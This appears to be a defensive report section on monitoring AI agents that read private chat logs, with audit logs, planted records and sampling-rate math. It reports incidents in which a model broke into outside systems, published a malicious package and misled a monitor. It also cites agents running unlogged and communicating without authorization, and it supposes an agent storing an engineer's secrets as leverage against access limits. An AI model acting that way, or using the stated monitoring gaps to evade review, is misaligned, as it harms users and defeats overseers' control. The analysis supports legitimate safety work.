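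The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. It also requires them to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent's misuse of private conversations might count as a serious incident, though this is untested. Like the GDPR's 72-hour rule, this duty does little if the developer never notices what the agent read.

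## Monitoring for misuse of the logs

A misaligned agent that reads private conversations can leave evidence in its session, which is the running record of its instructions, written reasoning and actions. It can also leave evidence in the logging store, which can record every read, including which identity made it, when, and how much text came back. A developer that watches only sessions relies partly on the agent's own description of its work, but the store's records alone show what the agent read without showing why.

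### What each kind of monitoring catches

Session monitoring usually means having another model read the transcript of the agent's session. Suppose an agent investigating a garbled answer opens 20 conversations, as its task allows, and in one of them an engineer describes his gambling debts. The agent writes in its reasoning that this could be useful if he ever tries to restrict its access. The database records only 20 permitted reads, so the monitor can detect the problem only from the transcript. The transcript would also show if the agent saved the message to a file or drafted an email to the engineer.

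The agent writes much of what the monitor reads, so it can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, on its models' break-ins at other organizations. They caught every incident except the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to judge that the model was doing no real harm.

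Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal evidence and thinks its reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when they saw the results of the original's actions one at a time, without the earlier context. A monitor might therefore do better if it judged the commands and results before reading the agent's explanation. Questioning the agent afterward is less reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

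The store's record doesn't have this weakness because the database writes it. If a query returns 4,000 messages, the record shows 4,000, whatever reason the agent gave for the query. The table compares the two kinds of record in five hypothetical cases.

| What the agent does | Session record | Store record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads far more than its task needs | Shows the queries | Shows the queries and the amount of text |
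| Reads only assigned conversations but keeps a secret from one | May show it in the reasoning or a saved file | Looks normal |
| Uses an engineer's token | Shows the agent taking the token | Shows the engineer as the reader |
| Works in a session that nobody logs | Nothing | Shows the reads |
| Reads a copy in an unmonitored folder | Shows the commands | Nothing |

A developer can also compare the record of reads with the record of sessions. A read with no matching session could mean that an agent is running unlogged or using somebody else's token. If the unlogged agents at Anthropic had opened conversations instead of deleting jobs, a daily comparison could have exposed them.

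Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, raised a related point in a September letter to Anthropic. He had asked for evidence about the break-ins that didn't come from transcripts, and wanted to know whether anyone had collected and reviewed network logs from the test environments. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't told him which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. That information would help show whether stored conversations are at risk.

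### Detecting misuse at the store

Monitoring the conversation logs for misuse requires an audit log that the agents can't alter. In its catalog of security controls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tells organizations to protect audit records from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. The options it lists include write-once storage and keeping the records on a separate system. An agent that helps run an AI developer's conversation database therefore shouldn't be able to administer the system that holds the audit log.

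The developer can also make tampering visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If e_i is entry number i in the log and H is the hash function, the system computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. An agent that removed one of Tuesday's reads would have to recompute all the later fingerprints, and the new ones wouldn't match a copy that another system had already received. But this check can't reveal a read that the database never logged.

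Logging can also stop without anyone noticing, as it did for classifier flags in the contractor case that The Next Web reported. A conversation store should therefore return text only when it can write to the audit log, even though this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Once the access log is reliable, volume is the easiest thing to check. If debugging agents normally open about 20 conversations, one that opens 2,000 needs an explanation. But a limit on each session can miss reading spread across many sessions. If a thousand sessions each opened 20 extra conversations, they would expose 20,000, and none would stand out. The developer should also total the reads by model and by type of task, and count how often different sessions open the same person's conversations. That last count is most likely to catch an agent behaving like the Twitter employee who kept returning to a single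 critic's account.

Comparing a query with the agent's task can reveal even very small-scale misuse. An agent explaining a drop in a usage chart needs counts from the events table. If it searches messages for a surname or the word "merger", the query doesn't fit the task, even if it returns only three rows. Fixed rules can catch obvious mismatches by listing the columns and filters that each type of task normally uses, and a model can judge the rest. The model should get the task from the original ticket and the query from the database, because relying on the agent's summary would introduce the same weakness as session monitoring.

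This comparison works poorly for broad tasks such as investigating abuse, where an agent has to look up particular people and read disturbing messages, so almost any query could be legitimate. False alarms are a problem too. If agents ran 100,000 queries a day and the check wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get 100 false alarms a day and might soon stop reviewing them carefully.

Planted records can produce far fewer false alarms. The security team adds made-up conversations that no legitimate task would open. In one, an invented engineer might paste a cloud password. Opening the conversation triggers one alert, and trying the password triggers another. The second alert works even if the agent found the password in an unmonitored copy of the logs. It is also stronger evidence of misuse, though an overeager agent might try the password just to finish its task.

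The chance of catching an agent with planted conversations depends on how it searches. If one conversation in 10,000 is planted, an agent that opens 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of opening a planted one. An agent looking for secrets wouldn't choose at random, so the planted conversations should resemble what it would look for. If 1% of the conversations that seem to contain cloud passwords are planted, an agent that opens 100 of them has about a 63% chance of opening a planted one.

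Agents that read every conversation, such as those that sort them by topic, will open planted records as part of their job, so only their use of a fake password would suggest misuse. Planted records would also slightly distort usage statistics, but the program that produces the totals could exclude them using a list that neither analysts nor their agents can see.

None of these checks would detect an agent that read only what its task required and kept the useful parts. They also depend on the developer knowing where all the readable copies are. According to rud.is, Anthropic's list of ten controls for protecting model weights includes centralized monitoring with anomaly detection. Anthropic also says it has expanded monitoring of the machines its software runs on to reveal unexpected behavior as it happens. Neither description mentions alerts about who reads conversations.

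### How much of its agents' work Anthropic reviews

Anthropic has published more about session monitoring. The newsletter savvymonk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's automated monitoring covered at least 10% of Claude Code prompts for most employees. A model that checked code edits and commands raised about 10,000 flags a week, but nobody had tested the monitoring system end to end. In April, Anthropic listed better coverage as one of its aims.

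The August report describes two monitors that review the work of most internal users after the fact. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads only what the agent writes, so it may never see the private text an agent received from stored conversations. The other, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, which usually contain the results of the agent's earlier queries. The sampling rates in the table are those thezvi quotes from the report, and they match the rates in rud.is's summary.

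| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially impactful actions in the most common coding-agent software | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
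| All traffic | Prompts and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. According to rud.is, about half of the text that common agent software processes reaches the second monitor at some point, so the 0.2% rate doesn't describe Anthropic's agents in general. It might apply to an agent that an engineer built with unusual software to debug the chat product, but an agent working in Claude Code would get much more attention.

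An agent that sorts conversations in a pipeline might get less monitoring. Anthropic leaves some non-coding work out of this monitoring, though it logs most of that work. thezvi also reports that the monitoring excludes steps in which the agent doesn't use a tool. An agent that receives a conversation and returns the label "divorce" may never need a tool, so some of the agents that read the most private text may be among the least monitored.

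rud.is says that all the hacking-test incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic's August 31 update doesn't confirm that rate. It says that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterward.

These rates are from mid-July, and Anthropic's update on its wider monitoring does not include newer ones. At that time, the monitoring also did not cover some employees at all. This is worse than sampling their agents' work at a low rate, because the monitor would never review any of their sessions, however many they ran.

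The monitors look for deception, serious violations of what the user wanted, deliberate sabotage, weakened security, attempts to avoid observation and anything that contributes to one of the report's eight risk pathways. This list does not explicitly include unnecessary reading of private chats, though a monitor might treat it as a violation of the user's intent. Adding it to the list would take little effort.

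A second stage filters out common false alarms, and staff review about 50 agent trajectories a week. thezvi says the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. If the August monitors raised as many flags as the February system, about 54 a week would remain, close to the number staff review. But the filter also discards many real problems, and in two cases it discarded most of them.

### What a sampling rate means

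If a monitor reviews a fraction s of all sessions at random, and an agent misuses conversations in n independent sessions, the chance that the monitor reviews at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each session is independently reviewed with probability s, the chance that all n misuse sessions escape review is (1 − s)^n. At s = 0.2%, the chance of reviewing at least one of 100 misuse sessions is about 18%.

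| Sampling rate | 1 session | 10 sessions | 100 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore tends to catch large campaigns but miss rare misuse. If the monitor reviews 25% of sessions, the first misuse session it sees is on average the fourth, and at 0.2% it is the 500th. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would probably review at least one session from an agent that threatened hundreds of users. It would almost certainly miss an agent that read three engineers' chats to learn how a monitor works, which might be the more dangerous use of the logs.

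Reviewing a session doesn't guarantee that anyone recognizes the misuse. If the monitor and its filter together catch 40% of the misuse they review, the chance of catching at least one of 100 sessions at the 0.2% rate falls from 18% to about 8%.

The formula also simplifies how Anthropic samples. Anthropic's sampling rates apply to pieces of traffic, so a long session has many chances of being selected. If a session contained 50 requests and the monitor sampled each independently at 0.2%, it would select at least one about 10% of the time, though that request might look harmless. The chances of detection are also probably not independent, because a monitor that accepts a bad explanation once may accept it every time. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

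A developer has much less reason to sample when monitoring access to the log store than when monitoring transcripts. Having a large model read every transcript is expensive, but the entry for one database read may be only a line or two long. Ordinary software can check every entry for volume, unusual filters and access to planted records, then send the few odd ones to a model or a person.

### What late detection can still prevent

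Anthropic learned in August about a break-in that happened in January. Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed its agents communicating without authorization in late May but nobody escalated it. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Better sampling wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the team had already seen the warning sign.

Late detection is most useful against harm that takes time. If an agent has collected material for blackmail but hasn't yet used it, the developer can shut the agent down and warn the target. If it has begun to influence a series of decisions, people can review the decisions already made and stop the rest. A stolen password is more urgent because the owner has to change it before the agent uses it.

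The developer may be able to erase what an agent learned from the logs, which it couldn't do with a human insider. If the private text exists only in the agent's session, deleting the session removes it. But the agent may have copied it to a shared memory, a file or a message, so the developer has to search those too, and it has to keep the session out of training data. Once the agent has sent the text outside the company, nobody can reliably get every copy back.

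Preventing misuse of the logs requires a check before the agent receives or sends the text. In its testing environments, Anthropic now has a classifier that can block an escape attempt before the command runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in the break-ins. But it added these monitors after it knew about the first three incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

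A conversation store could likewise hold back unusual results until a check finishes. A query for a row count would go through immediately, while one for 500 messages about a named person would wait. The delay would annoy staff during an outage, but it would affect few queries if most tasks used only totals.

### The records that monitoring creates

Monitoring an agent can create new copies of private conversations. Suppose a debugging agent opens a user's chat and the developer saves the session for review. The user then deletes the chat. The original disappears within 30 days, but its full text may remain in the agent's transcript for as long as the monitoring team keeps that transcript. A misaligned agent that could read such transcripts could see private chats without access to the chat database.

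These archives can be very large. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts from tests, training environments, sub-agents and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the transcripts, if any, contain users' conversations.

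The search is also a good argument for keeping transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted them after 30 days, it couldn't have found the January incident in August. Anthropic's 30-day rule for business customers rests on similar reasoning.

Anthropic plans to collect more logs. thezvi quotes its goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from both people and models. Such an archive could expose misuse that no single system's logs would reveal. But it would also put employees' work on safety tests, flagged transcripts and perhaps fragments of users' chats in one place, which a misaligned agent would find very useful.

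The developer can reduce this conflict by leaving the private text out of saved sessions. When a query returns messages, the transcript can store their record numbers instead. An approved investigator can use the numbers to find the originals, and once a user deletes a chat, its number no longer retrieves anything. The transcript will still contain anything the agent quoted or paraphrased in its own writing. Evidence can also disappear before anyone suspects misuse, so the developer should be able to preserve particular records once an investigation begins.

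The developer could also delete full transcripts after a month or two but keep a record of who read what for a year. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard requires companies that handle card data to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months ready for analysis. Access records reveal much less than transcripts, but they aren't harmless. A saved query for one named person's messages about cancer is sensitive even without the results.

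Under the GDPR, securing networks and information is a legitimate reason for this kind of monitoring, as long as the processing of personal data is strictly necessary and proportionate. Recording every read of a conversation store should be easy to justify on that basis, but keeping for several years every word that every agent saw would be much harder.

The monitors need limits too, because they are also models that read private text. A monitor that can only return a flag and a short reason has little need for internet access or the ability to query the log store. Other agents shouldn't be able to read its results, because a list of what it caught would help them work out what it missed.

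Giving agents less private text would do the most to reduce the conflict between keeping transcripts and protecting users' privacy. If an agent receives only a row count, its transcript contains no private text, and the developer can keep it for years with little risk to users. For agents that have to read conversations, the access record should at least identify the accounts whose conversations were read. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk, and without that record it may not know whom to tell.
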